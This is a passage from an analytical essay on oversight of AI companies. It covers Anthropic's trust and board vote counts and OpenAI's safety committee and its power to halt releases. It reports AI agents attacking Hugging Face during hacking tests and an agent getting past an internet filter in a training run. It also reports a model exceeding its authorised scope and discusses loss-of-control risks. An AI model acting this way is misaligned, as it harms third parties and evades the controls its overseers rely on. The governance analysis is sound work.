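The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on 18 November and that trading began on Nasdaq the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported proceeds of $81.3 billion. Investors usually pay and receive their stock within a few business days of pricing, which closes the offering, and Anthropic planned to issue the founders' share just before that. The new terms are almost certainly in force, but the binding text is the certificate that Anthropic filed with Delaware for the closing,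 which could differ in detail from a prospectus written weeks earlier.

### The seventh director

Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", but does not list any exceptions there. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes one that could decide whether the chief executive is dismissed. The trust elects three directors directly, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but can neither appoint nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

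This is thin evidence for such an important rule. Head Topics compiled its article from a CTV News story with the help of AI, and it gives the founders' voting share as 51 per cent instead of 50.1. The Tech Portal reports only that the trust's share elects four of the seven directors. Both reports can be right if the seventh director counts as one of the trust's four but needs the committee's approval.

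The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries Reuters' reading of the filing, makes the rule more plausible. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls a majority of the board. The trust's own power therefore makes it legal for her to sit on the committee. If Head Topics is right about the consent rule, she also has a say over the one director the trust most needs.

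The seat Kreps left empty is probably the one in question, since the trust has three other directors, the same number it can elect alone.

### Counting the votes

Attendance matters as well as the number of allies. Under section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, a board normally needs a majority of its full number of directors for a quorum, and lawyers usually count vacant seats. A seven-seat board therefore needs four directors present even if only six seats are filled. A motion then passes if most of the directors present vote for it. A company can set stricter rules.

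Suppose that, under the October certificate, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan wanted to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, while he, Daniela Amodei and Razavi opposed it. If all six voted, the motion would fail in a 3–3 tie, even though he would lose his casting vote because of the conflict of interest. If he left the room, the motion would pass 3–2. If he stayed and abstained, it would fail, because three is not a majority of the six directors present. If all three opponents stayed away, the other three could not hold a valid meeting.

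The trustees could have avoided all this by filling their empty seat. That would have given them four directors, enough for a quorum on their own and a 4–3 majority if everyone attended. In the certificate, loops found no requirement for anyone else's consent to the appointment, though the Voting Agreement might have contained one. Razavi might also have provided the fourth vote. Investors had chosen her, so the founders could not simply have replaced her for supporting the trust.

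Even this route would have been tight with nine days before a launch. The trustees would have had to find someone willing to join the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars and vote to dismiss its chief executive within the week. A director who did so on her first day would also struggle to show that her decision was informed, which the legal protection for PBC directors requires. A candidate chosen in advance who already knew the company would have saved several days, and a full board would have saved more.

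If Head Topics is right, after the offering the trustees can count on three seats, which they can fill without anyone's approval. They can also replace a director in one of those seats who backs out. While the seventh seat is empty, the directors whom the founders elect can tie the vote or prevent a quorum, as in October, but the trustees can no longer break the deadlock by themselves. They would have to ask the nominating committee to approve a new director. The request would probably alert Amodei through his sister, and the committee could delay its decision.

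If someone does fill the seventh seat, that person holds the deciding vote. The trust cannot dismiss her for refusing to act against Amodei, and the founders cannot easily dismiss her for agreeing to, because her seat belongs to the trust's class. She may be the most secure director on the board, but whether that helps the trustees depends on whom the committee was willing to accept.

The investors' seat no longer gives the trust a way to remove the chief executive. With 50.1 per cent of the general vote, the founders decide all three of the other seats. If a director in Razavi's old position sided with the trust, they could replace her once they had time to vote.

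| Arrangement | Seats the trust fills alone | Votes needed if every director attends | Source of the fourth vote | Who can cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026, one trust seat empty | 3 filled, 1 open to it | 4 of 6 | Razavi, or a new trust director | The three other directors, by staying away |
| October 2026, all seats full | 4 | 4 of 7 | The trust's own fourth director | Mainly the trustees themselves |
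| After the offering, seventh seat empty | 3 | 4 of 6 | A director the founders elected | The three other directors and the nominating committee |
| After the offering, seventh seat full | 3 | 4 of 7 | The seventh director | The seventh director, by hesitating |
| After the offering, if no consent rule exists | 4 | 4 of 7 | The trust's own fourth director | Mainly the trustees themselves |

The table assumes that all the trust's directors agree with the trustees. If one refuses, the trustees must replace that director first, which takes time and makes their intention obvious. The trustees also have to agree among themselves. In October, with four in office and one seat empty, they could have split 2–2, and Anthropic has not explained in any of its announcements how they would resolve a tie.

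The founders could also try to change the board's voting rules. Section 109 of the Delaware Code lets voting stockholders amend a company's bylaws, and bylaws can raise the number of votes a board needs to act. The *Gorman* ruling allows procedural bylaws of this kind. Unless Anthropic's certificate prevents it, four founders could vote for a bylaw requiring five of the seven directors to approve a dismissal. Even if the trust alone had filled four seats, those four directors would then be too few to dismiss the chief executive.

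### What could happen after the vote

Amodei would lose his job but probably not his place on the board, because the founders control his seat. As a director, he would keep his vote and his right to see the company's papers. Four of the seven founders could remove him from the board, but he and his sister would need only two others to prevent that.

The founders may also be able to reverse the trust's decision. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic states on the prospectus cover that Class E shares carry votes "only on certain limited matters" but does not name those matters. The shares have no economic rights and no vote in ordinary elections, so an override would be an obvious use for them. That makes Mowshowitz's reading credible, but the cover does not confirm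 it, and his summary gives no thresholds for an override.

If he is right, Anthropic has moved the failsafe closer to the people the trust oversees. According to the lawyers' 2023 account, using it required a supermajority of all stockholders, with the threshold rising over time, so many outside investors would have had to agree. The founders and employees who would now hold it are nearly all operators. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to bring back Altman, whereas Anthropic's could get the same result by voting. Class E carries no economic rights, but most of its holders presumably also own ordinary shares, so they would have a financial interest in the outcome.

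How quickly founders and staff can act matters as much as the threshold for an override. If an override takes a formal meeting with weeks of notice, the directors could appoint a successor, who could settle in before the vote. If founders and staff can sign written consents, they might undo the dismissal within days. But if they can change only the trust and its future appointments, and not reverse the directors' decision, Amodei would remain dismissed until a new board majority reinstated him.

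The months after the offering are an awkward time to remove the chief executive. The Tech Portal reports that most existing shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, and the founders for up to a year. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day. A dismissal in this period could reduce the value of the shares employees cannot yet sell, and they would see the loss on a public exchange within minutes. OpenAI's employees were in a similar position in 2023, while waiting for a tender offer.

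Anthropic's directors have more financial room to remove a chief executive than OpenAI's had. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's expected share of the proceeds at about $79.4 billion. No investor could stop the company from paying salaries by delaying a funding round. But $69.8 billion of its purchase and lease commitments fall due within 12 months, nearly all of them for computing power and infrastructure, so a supplier that took Amodei's side could still do more damage than a shareholder.

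The directors could also cite a public promise. On the day of the debut, Amodei said that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they are safe. If he had hidden a failed test to protect a launch date, the board could tell the staff exactly which promise he had broken, which OpenAI's directors never managed to do. An undecided director might then be less willing to defend him, though the trust would still not have a fourth vote of its own.

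These arrangements will change again when the founders leave. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. It would no longer face a single bloc with half the general vote. But stockholders normally need cause to remove a director with a staggered term, so the trust could replace a reluctant director as freely as it can now only if the certificate made an exception for it.

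### Undisclosed terms, empty seats and expertise

Critics have doubted the trust's power for years, mostly because so much about it was secret. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The title may claim too much, because outsiders could not tell whether the stockholders' power to override the trust was weak or strong. But the post is right to put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which has cited the trust as a reason to believe it will put its mission first.

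loops, who was much less hostile, wanted Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and the Voting Agreement, and expected that the offering might force it to. The prospectus has met part of the demand by making public the founders' majority and the role of each share class. A reader who wants to count votes in a crisis needs the full text of the agreements, because a single clause about consent or notice can matter more than the number of seats.

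The vacancies are harder to excuse. By October, the trust's fourth board seat had been empty for five months, and the trustees could have filled it on their own at any point. They may have had good reasons to wait. A suitable director needs experience of large companies, some understanding of AI, and no conflict of interest with a firm that sells to almost every industry. With the offering approaching, candidates may also have wanted to know the final rules. But if Head Topics is right, the trustees waited so long that they now need permission to fill the seat.

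The trustees may also not know enough about AI. Anthropic says the trust has expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees serving in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The four cover policy, security and social enterprise well, but none of them became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

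That matters less than it would for directors, because trustees choose people and don't have to judge a model's test results. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, so he should be used to assessing technical claims outside his own field. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* notes that the trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. If Adams and Ferreira are right about friendly boards, this advisory role gives Amodei a reason to keep the trustees informed. In an emergency, though, trustees who cannot tell a serious finding from an ordinary one may wait for their directors to warn them, and those directors get most of their information from Amodei's staff.

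Turnover adds to the difficulty. Two of the four trustees had served for less than six months when trading began. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background in law and international affairs Shah had praised when Anthropic announced his appointment, was no longer listed as a trustee. New trustees have no long friendships with the executives to protect, but they have also had little time to learn which of the company's several thousand pages of safety reports need closer scrutiny, or whom to ask about them.

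Outside experts expect the trust to be tested when safety is expensive. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the journalists whose story Head Topics rewrote that the trust could hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought the company's commitment would become clear only once the public benefit and profit conflicted. Neither prediction helps much with the vote count, but both describe the situation in which the trustees would need the votes.

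Morley and colleagues, who designed the trust, called it "a kind of modest experiment". They defended the stockholders' failsafe by arguing that nobody had tried such an arrangement before, and that somebody had to be able to correct five people with no stake in the company if they turned out to be foolish or fell under the influence of one faction. They also planned to make the failsafe harder to use as the company learned how the trust worked in practice.

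That is a fair defence of a temporary check on a new body, but a weaker one of the reported consent rule, which would prevent the trustees from completing their majority before they had used it, let alone misused it. The trust was supposed to gain more independence with experience. So far there is no public record of its directors voting against Amodei on anything important, so the founders have had little evidence that the trustees needed closer supervision.

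## Can a power to halt a release replace dismissal?

Anthropic's trustees need a majority of the company's board to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can halt a model's release without having to dismiss anyone. With that power, the overseers in the water-utility example could have stopped the launch within the nine days and dealt later with whoever hid the test result.

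Most of the committee's current legal basis dates from OpenAI's restructuring on 28 October 2025. OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to keep the nonprofit in charge. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions Delaware obtained. California's are in its attorney general's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI (2025).

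### Who controls the company's board

Under the memorandum, the foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can also remove them. It holds these rights through Class N shares, which only its own board can decide to give up. The PBC also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell major assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.

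Other shareholders have a limited say. Under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers and former OpenAI staff who opposed the restructuring. The foundation then owned 26 per cent of the equity. If every share carried one vote, removing a director without the foundation's support would have taken about nine-tenths of the remaining votes, and the foundation would still have chosen the replacement.

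On paper, this gives the foundation more control than Anthropic's trust has, since the trust elects at most four of seven directors. But nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board. At the restructuring, the only exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC. Delaware required at least two exceptions within a year. In September 2026 the foundation's board gained Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano attends the PBC's board only as a non-voting observer, so he appears to be the second exception. California's version of the requirement calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, which could mean someone who was already on the foundation's board in 2025.

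Not For Private Gain argues that the foundation's power to appoint and remove the directors who sit on both boards means almost nothing if they put the PBC first. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors behind the 2023 dismissal at least tried to do so, but they failed.

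Dismissing the chief executive has since become harder. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) summarises an analysis by Musk's expert witness, David Schizer, of the bylaws OpenAI adopted in October 2025. Removing the chief executive now requires the votes of two-thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. With eight such directors, for example, six would have to agree, so three could block the removal. The foundation could replace reluctant directors, but most of the people voting to replace them would be the same PBC directors.

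### What the directors may consider

Directors of a PBC usually have to balance competing interests, but OpenAI's certificate removes that duty on questions of safety and security. On those questions, the California Attorney General required the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". A director who votes to delay a dangerous model therefore doesn't have to show that the delay is fair to investors.

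The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety question. It covers everything the SSC decides, but Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a follow-up review that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. Lobbying against a safety law, for instance, might fall outside the rule. The foundation also has money at stake, even if a particular director doesn't. Its holding was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and nearly $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A long halt could reduce how much the foundation can give away, and its directors might come to see that as harm to the mission.

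The attorneys general can enforce these duties, which fills a gap in ordinary PBC law, where only shareholders can sue. In principle they could act against foundation directors who let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. The notice they receive is about the structure of the company, however:

- California gets at least 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC, a material cut in the foundation's rights over the board, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.
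- California also gets advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, with no set number of days.
- Delaware gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

None of these terms requires OpenAI to report a failed test before a launch. Senior people from the PBC must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's mission committee must do so twice a year. Unless one of those meetings fell within the nine days, the water-utility model could be on sale before either office heard about the failed test.

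### What the committee can order

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, dates from December 2023, a month after the dismissal. It left release decisions to executives but gave the board the right to reverse them. To stop a release, the board therefore had to learn of the decision and reverse it before the launch.

In September 2024, the nonprofit's board gave the SSC authority to oversee safety in how models are developed and deployed, in a written consent that OpenAI has not published. The 2025 memorandum goes further by requiring a contract between the foundation and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards and halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

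An approval right is stronger than a right to reverse, because it should make the executives wait for the committee. Whether they have to wait depends on the contract, which is also unpublished. If a release counts as approved after, say, three days without an objection, the committee is in the same position as the 2023 board.

Fortune (2025) described the SSC as a four-person panel whose concerns run from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. The three members other than Kolter must also have been directors of the PBC, since he was then the only foundation director not on the PBC's board. Christiano has since joined the panel. If the others have stayed, directors who sit on both boards still hold three of the five seats and can outvote Kolter and Christiano. In San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, Steven Adler, who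 once led a product safety team at OpenAI, argued for more independence and hoped for a body that felt no "pull toward profits".

Kolter may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives the information its directors regularly get, and anything further they are given on safety. That protects him from the board withholding its papers, but not from an executive who misleads the board. In the water-utility example, the chief executive removed the result from the directors' papers, so someone with Kolter's access would have received the same incomplete set.

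The foundation could also get the facts from a full-time technical team working for the SSC. The PBC must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although the foundation had hired people to make grants. At the Musk trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny that the nonprofit oversees the PBC. Still, part-time directors without their own staff have to take most test results on trust.

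The memorandum gives the PBC no appeal against a halt, but a determined majority of the foundation's directors could probably end one by replacing the SSC's members or changing its mandate. Most of those directors also run the PBC. The SSC is a committee of the foundation's board, and a board can usually make such changes to its committees. California would get notice of a material change in the mandate, and any decision about safety would still have to rest on the mission alone. The memorandum requires the SSC's chair to stay off the PBC's board, but it doesn't require notice of a change in membership.

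### Who stopped what

The best evidence that the power works is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said that the SSC had "formally requested a delay of models" twice and had held up others by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. That is a better record than dismissal has at OpenAI, where the one attempt failed. The testimony also partly answers Weissman, who spoke before it was public.

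The evidence is still only a sentence or two of testimony from the committee's own chair, in a case against OpenAI. He did not say which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. Executives may have accepted the committee's authority, or the delays may have mattered too little for them to object. A committee that has delayed a minor model for a week doesn't know what would happen if it stopped a flagship model in the month before a share offering.

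A much more serious problem arose in the summer of 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the tests. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July, days before the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, it is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about these earlier failures. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

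In August OpenAI paused some training and testing as Astra, its next model, approached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Under the framework, the company must stop further development at that level, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached it. The pause therefore looks like a management decision under the company's own policy.

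OpenAI announced a wider pause in September. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In the same week, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

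| Decision | Who made it, on the public evidence | What it implies about the SSC's power |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays, before May 2026 | The SSC | It worked, at unknown cost to the company |
| Resuming hacking tests, 7 July | OpenAI staff | The committee's role is unknown |
| Pausing some Astra work, August | Probably management, under its own framework | Nothing |
| Pausing training and tool use, September | OpenAI; the SSC's part is not established | Nothing, unless the SSC ordered it |
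| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI; the SSC's part is not established | Nothing, unless the SSC ordered it |

The SSC has the power to order a model shelved, and Kolter's testimony suggests that its questions alone can delay a launch. It may have played an undisclosed part in September. But a halt that managers choose shows that OpenAI's executives will sometimes give up a launch when they think a model is unsafe, and the overseers need their power for when the executives won't. Outside assessors cannot have made any of these decisions from inside the company under the present scheme, because OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments only in November.

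### Halting compared with dismissal

A halt is faster than a dismissal because it takes less preparation. The overseers don't need to find a successor, negotiate severance or publicly explain a year of the chief executive's conduct. They only have to believe the model may be dangerous, whereas to dismiss the chief executive they also have to establish what he knew. At OpenAI, a majority of a small committee can presumably order a halt, while a dismissal reportedly takes two-thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors.

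A halt is also easier to undo than a dismissal. If the warning proves false, the committee approves the release and the company has lost some sales. Three directors lost their seats when the 2023 dismissal was reversed. A mistaken release can be harder to reverse than either, because although OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, nobody can recall a model that outsiders have copied.

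The stronger the warning, the longer a halt should last. Suppose that preventing a real danger is worth 10, as before, and that each week of delay loses 1 but gives the engineers time to repair the fault. A single warning, with a 16 per cent chance of being right, justifies a halt of about a week and a half. If an independent check supports the warning, the chance rises to 62 per cent and the halt can last about six weeks. If the check contradicts it, the chance falls to 2 per cent, which justifies little more than a day. For a danger ten times as bad, all of these periods would be ten times as long. A halt is therefore most useful to make time for the checks that a dismissal would need anyway.

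Staff lose less from a halt than from a dismissal. Their chief executive keeps his job, so they have no ousted leader to rally behind, and a rival has no obvious moment to offer them all jobs. A delay can still hurt them if it threatens a share sale. OpenAI was reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, and a halt on its main product just before the offering might provoke some of the anger that the dismissal did. Repeated halts would also give researchers a reason to look for work at a company that releases what they build.

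Both powers rely on cooperation. A dismissal requires hundreds of people to keep working under someone new, while a halt requires a few people to refrain from launching a product. Anyone outside the company can see whether the product has launched, which probably makes a halt the easiest of the overseers' orders to enforce. Outsiders can't see whether the company has complied with an order about something inside its data centres.

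### Where a halt fails

The Hugging Face attack happened without a release. It came from models that OpenAI was still testing, so a committee that carefully examined every product could have missed it. Christiano expects more risks of this kind. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes how AI systems that carry out AI research could speed up their own improvement and lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He thinks full automation of that research could take anywhere from several months to several years. If he is right about the mechanism, the dangerous step would be putting the model to work inside the company, perhaps months before anyone asked the SSC to approve a product.

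The text leaves unclear whether the committee can stop training. Its authority covers "model development and deployment", and it can require "mitigation measures", which could well include stopping a training run. But the measures go "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", and an executive could argue that the committee can therefore demand nothing stronger than a halted release. The unpublished contract may settle the point. If it doesn't, the two sides would have to argue about it during an emergency.

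OpenAI's written policies are also weaker on internal use. Its Preparedness Framework applies to models that the company uses internally, but the separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, largely concerns models it deploys to outsiders. Not For Private Gain points out that a breach of the newer policy can bring penalties under Californian law. OpenAI therefore has a stronger legal reason to keep its promises about external deployment than its promises about internal use.

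OpenAI has since done more to control models before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes close monitoring of models in internal use and isolated environments for research. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads", introduced the same month. A tool like that could make it possible to halt training almost as quickly as a release. It would help the overseers only if they could order its use and check the result themselves. An executive with sole control of the tool could leave a training run going and tell them it had ended.

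Partners can also get around a halt. Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI employee who had signed the 2023 letter, testified that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's internal safety board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). The SSC did not exist then, but its approval right covers the actions of the PBC, and a partner that already has a copy of the model may be able to launch it alone. A workable halt needs a matching clause in the contracts with such partners.

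The hardest case for a power to halt a release is an executive who deceives the overseers. According to AI Directory, Mira Murati made sure a model went through the safety board after Altman, by her account, gave her a false reason for it to skip the review. The review took place because Murati, a senior colleague, had checked his claim, and the nonprofit's directors played no part in it. If she had been less careful or more frightened, the overseers would have had no reason to halt the release.

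A halt is also a poor deterrent to this kind of deception. Suppose a chief executive who reports a failed test honestly will face a four-week delay. If he hides it, the overseers have an even chance of finding out, and if they do, they impose the same four weeks. Hiding the result therefore cuts his expected delay to two weeks. To remove that advantage, the overseers must add a penalty at least as bad for him as another four weeks of delay. If the chance of detection is only one in four, the added penalty must be at least as bad as twelve weeks. It should also fall on him personally, since a longer halt would punish staff and customers as well. The overseers therefore need some power over the executive's job or pay in reserve, even if they hope to use only the halt.

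### From a request for documents to a new board

Some powers fall between a halt and a dismissal in severity, and several are milder than either. Under the theory of graduated sanctions, overseers would start with mild measures and escalate only when necessary. At OpenAI, different bodies hold different powers.

| Power, from mildest to most severe | Who holds it at OpenAI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
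| Demand documents and access to staff | The foundation, through its right to resources | Knowing what to ask for |
| Withhold approval until more tests are done | The SSC | The company's own staff may run the tests |
| Require safeguards | The SSC | Part-time members must judge whether they work |
| Halt a release | The SSC | Partners may already have the model |
| Halt training or internal use | Possibly the SSC | Unclear authority; hard to verify |
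| Suspend an executive or take safety decisions away from him | The PBC's board | The SSC has no vote there |
| Dismiss the chief executive | Reportedly two-thirds of the PBC's nonemployee directors | A minority can block it |
| Replace the PBC's directors | The foundation's board | Most of its members would be voting on their own seats |

The SSC holds most of the milder powers in this table, but it cannot suspend or dismiss an executive or replace the PBC's directors. If its members discovered that an executive had hidden a test, Kolter could attend the PBC board meeting that discussed it but could not vote. If the foundation voted on whether to replace that board, everyone voting except Kolter and Christiano would have their own seat at stake.

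The committee might still be able to make the PBC's directors decide whether to suspend the suspected executive. It could refuse to approve any further release until someone else was in charge of safety testing, on the grounds that no result he had handled was reliable. Changing who reports the results is arguably a mitigation measure, and it addresses a real danger. The directors would then have to suspend him or lose every launch, and the law would forbid them to treat shareholders' losses as a reason to keep him. They might reply that the committee was trying to run the company, and the foundation's board might agree and replace the committee's members. But releases would already have stopped when the dispute began, and the executive would need the overseers' consent to resume them.

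## Should anyone be able to overrule the overseers?

Overseers who can stop every launch until they get their way could do so for a bad reason, such as a misread test or a cause that has little to do with the company's mission. An override gives someone else the right to reverse their decision or end their powers. It protects the company when overseers misuse their powers, but it can also protect a dishonest chief executive from overseers who are doing their job.

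Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), make the fullest case for an override in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. They study companies that raise money from investors and then let people who choose their own successors decide how much profit to give up for a mission. They count only three in which profit and mission conflicted sharply from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000.

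### The case against unaccountable overseers

A company that appoints such overseers assumes that people who answer only to themselves can represent society better than directors chosen by investors. Fried and Reiter doubt this. A company can tie a manager's pay to profits, but it cannot tie an overseer's pay to the good she does for humanity, because that goal is too open-ended. If investors cannot remove her either, she has little reason beyond her conscience to do the job well.

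Most critics conclude that overseers like this will do too little, since investors, founders and staff with shares all push for profit. Fried and Reiter agree that this may happen, but think overseers may also do too much. People who bear none of the cost may take a stand that harms investors and also sets back the mission as they understand it, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". If overseers cost investors money but advance the mission, the arrangement arguably worked as intended, so it has clearly failed only if both investors and the mission are worse off.

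By that test, Fried and Reiter count two failures among the three companies. OpenAI's directors put the investors' whole stake at risk by dismissing Altman, but he returned. The researchers with the strongest reputation for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, later founded competitors. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did little to prevent a repeat, because the foundation's directors still choose their own successors and must ignore profit on questions of safety.

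Fried and Reiter don't expect another crisis at OpenAI soon. Most of its present directors joined after the last one, and the board knows that if it abandoned a project, engineers could take it elsewhere. Rivals have also caught up, so holding OpenAI back would now do the public less good. But nobody can predict who will sit on the board in twenty years. They compare Ben & Jerry's, where the first independent directors had served quietly before the sale and nobody imagined what their successors would do.

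Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's override may be one reason the company has had no public crisis. When they wrote, a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust's powers. They expect trustees to stop short of provoking that many investors, because the trustees could lose their positions. They also expect investors not to use the override if humanity is really at risk, because most would agree with the overseers and the rest would fear public criticism or government intervention. In a summary of the paper, they predict that any company appointing such overseers in future will include an override.

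Their argument is mainly about the risk to investors, and they say they don't know whether society is better off with fully insulated overseers at OpenAI. They also doubt that overseers at one or two companies can do much good while competitors take up the projects those companies drop. Fried acknowledged in an interview with Fortune that nobody has tested Anthropic's override (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*).

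### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to keep a separate board there with eleven seats. Unilever filled two of them. Independent directors held the other nine. They elected their own colleagues and could be removed only if a majority of them requested it.

The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It directed the company's charitable giving and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity. Unilever owned all the shares, ran the finances and operations, and chose the chief executive after consulting the board.

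For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever dropped the plan.

The arrangement broke down over sales in the West Bank. Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence in Israel since the late 1980s, and his sales territory extended beyond the country's 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the West Bank. Zinger kept selling, and Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers based on where they live.

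On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The directors had not agreed to this promise, and they told NBC so.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotts of Israel. New York's fund held $111 million of the stock. Unilever's market value fell very quickly by almost $10 billion. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund was buying shares, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that September.

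Zinger had meanwhile sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him what he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever. A federal judge refused an injunction in August because the harm the board alleged was too speculative. The two sides settled in December, but by November 2024 they were back in court over the terms.

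Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Magnum then added a nine-year term limit to Ben & Jerry's bylaws and applied it retroactively, which disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the parent company's two appointees on the board. In early 2026, the former directors asked the court for permission to challenge the changes.

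### What the board's seats protected

*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), a law note from New York University, is more favorable to the board's powers. It compares ways of protecting a mission at Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Craigslist, the classified advertising site. It concludes that restricting who may own the shares protects a mission best, though this makes raising money harder. Control over board seats ranks second. Veto rights, caps on investors' returns and mission statements were less effective, and promises in a merger agreement were least effective because they depended on the buyer's goodwill.

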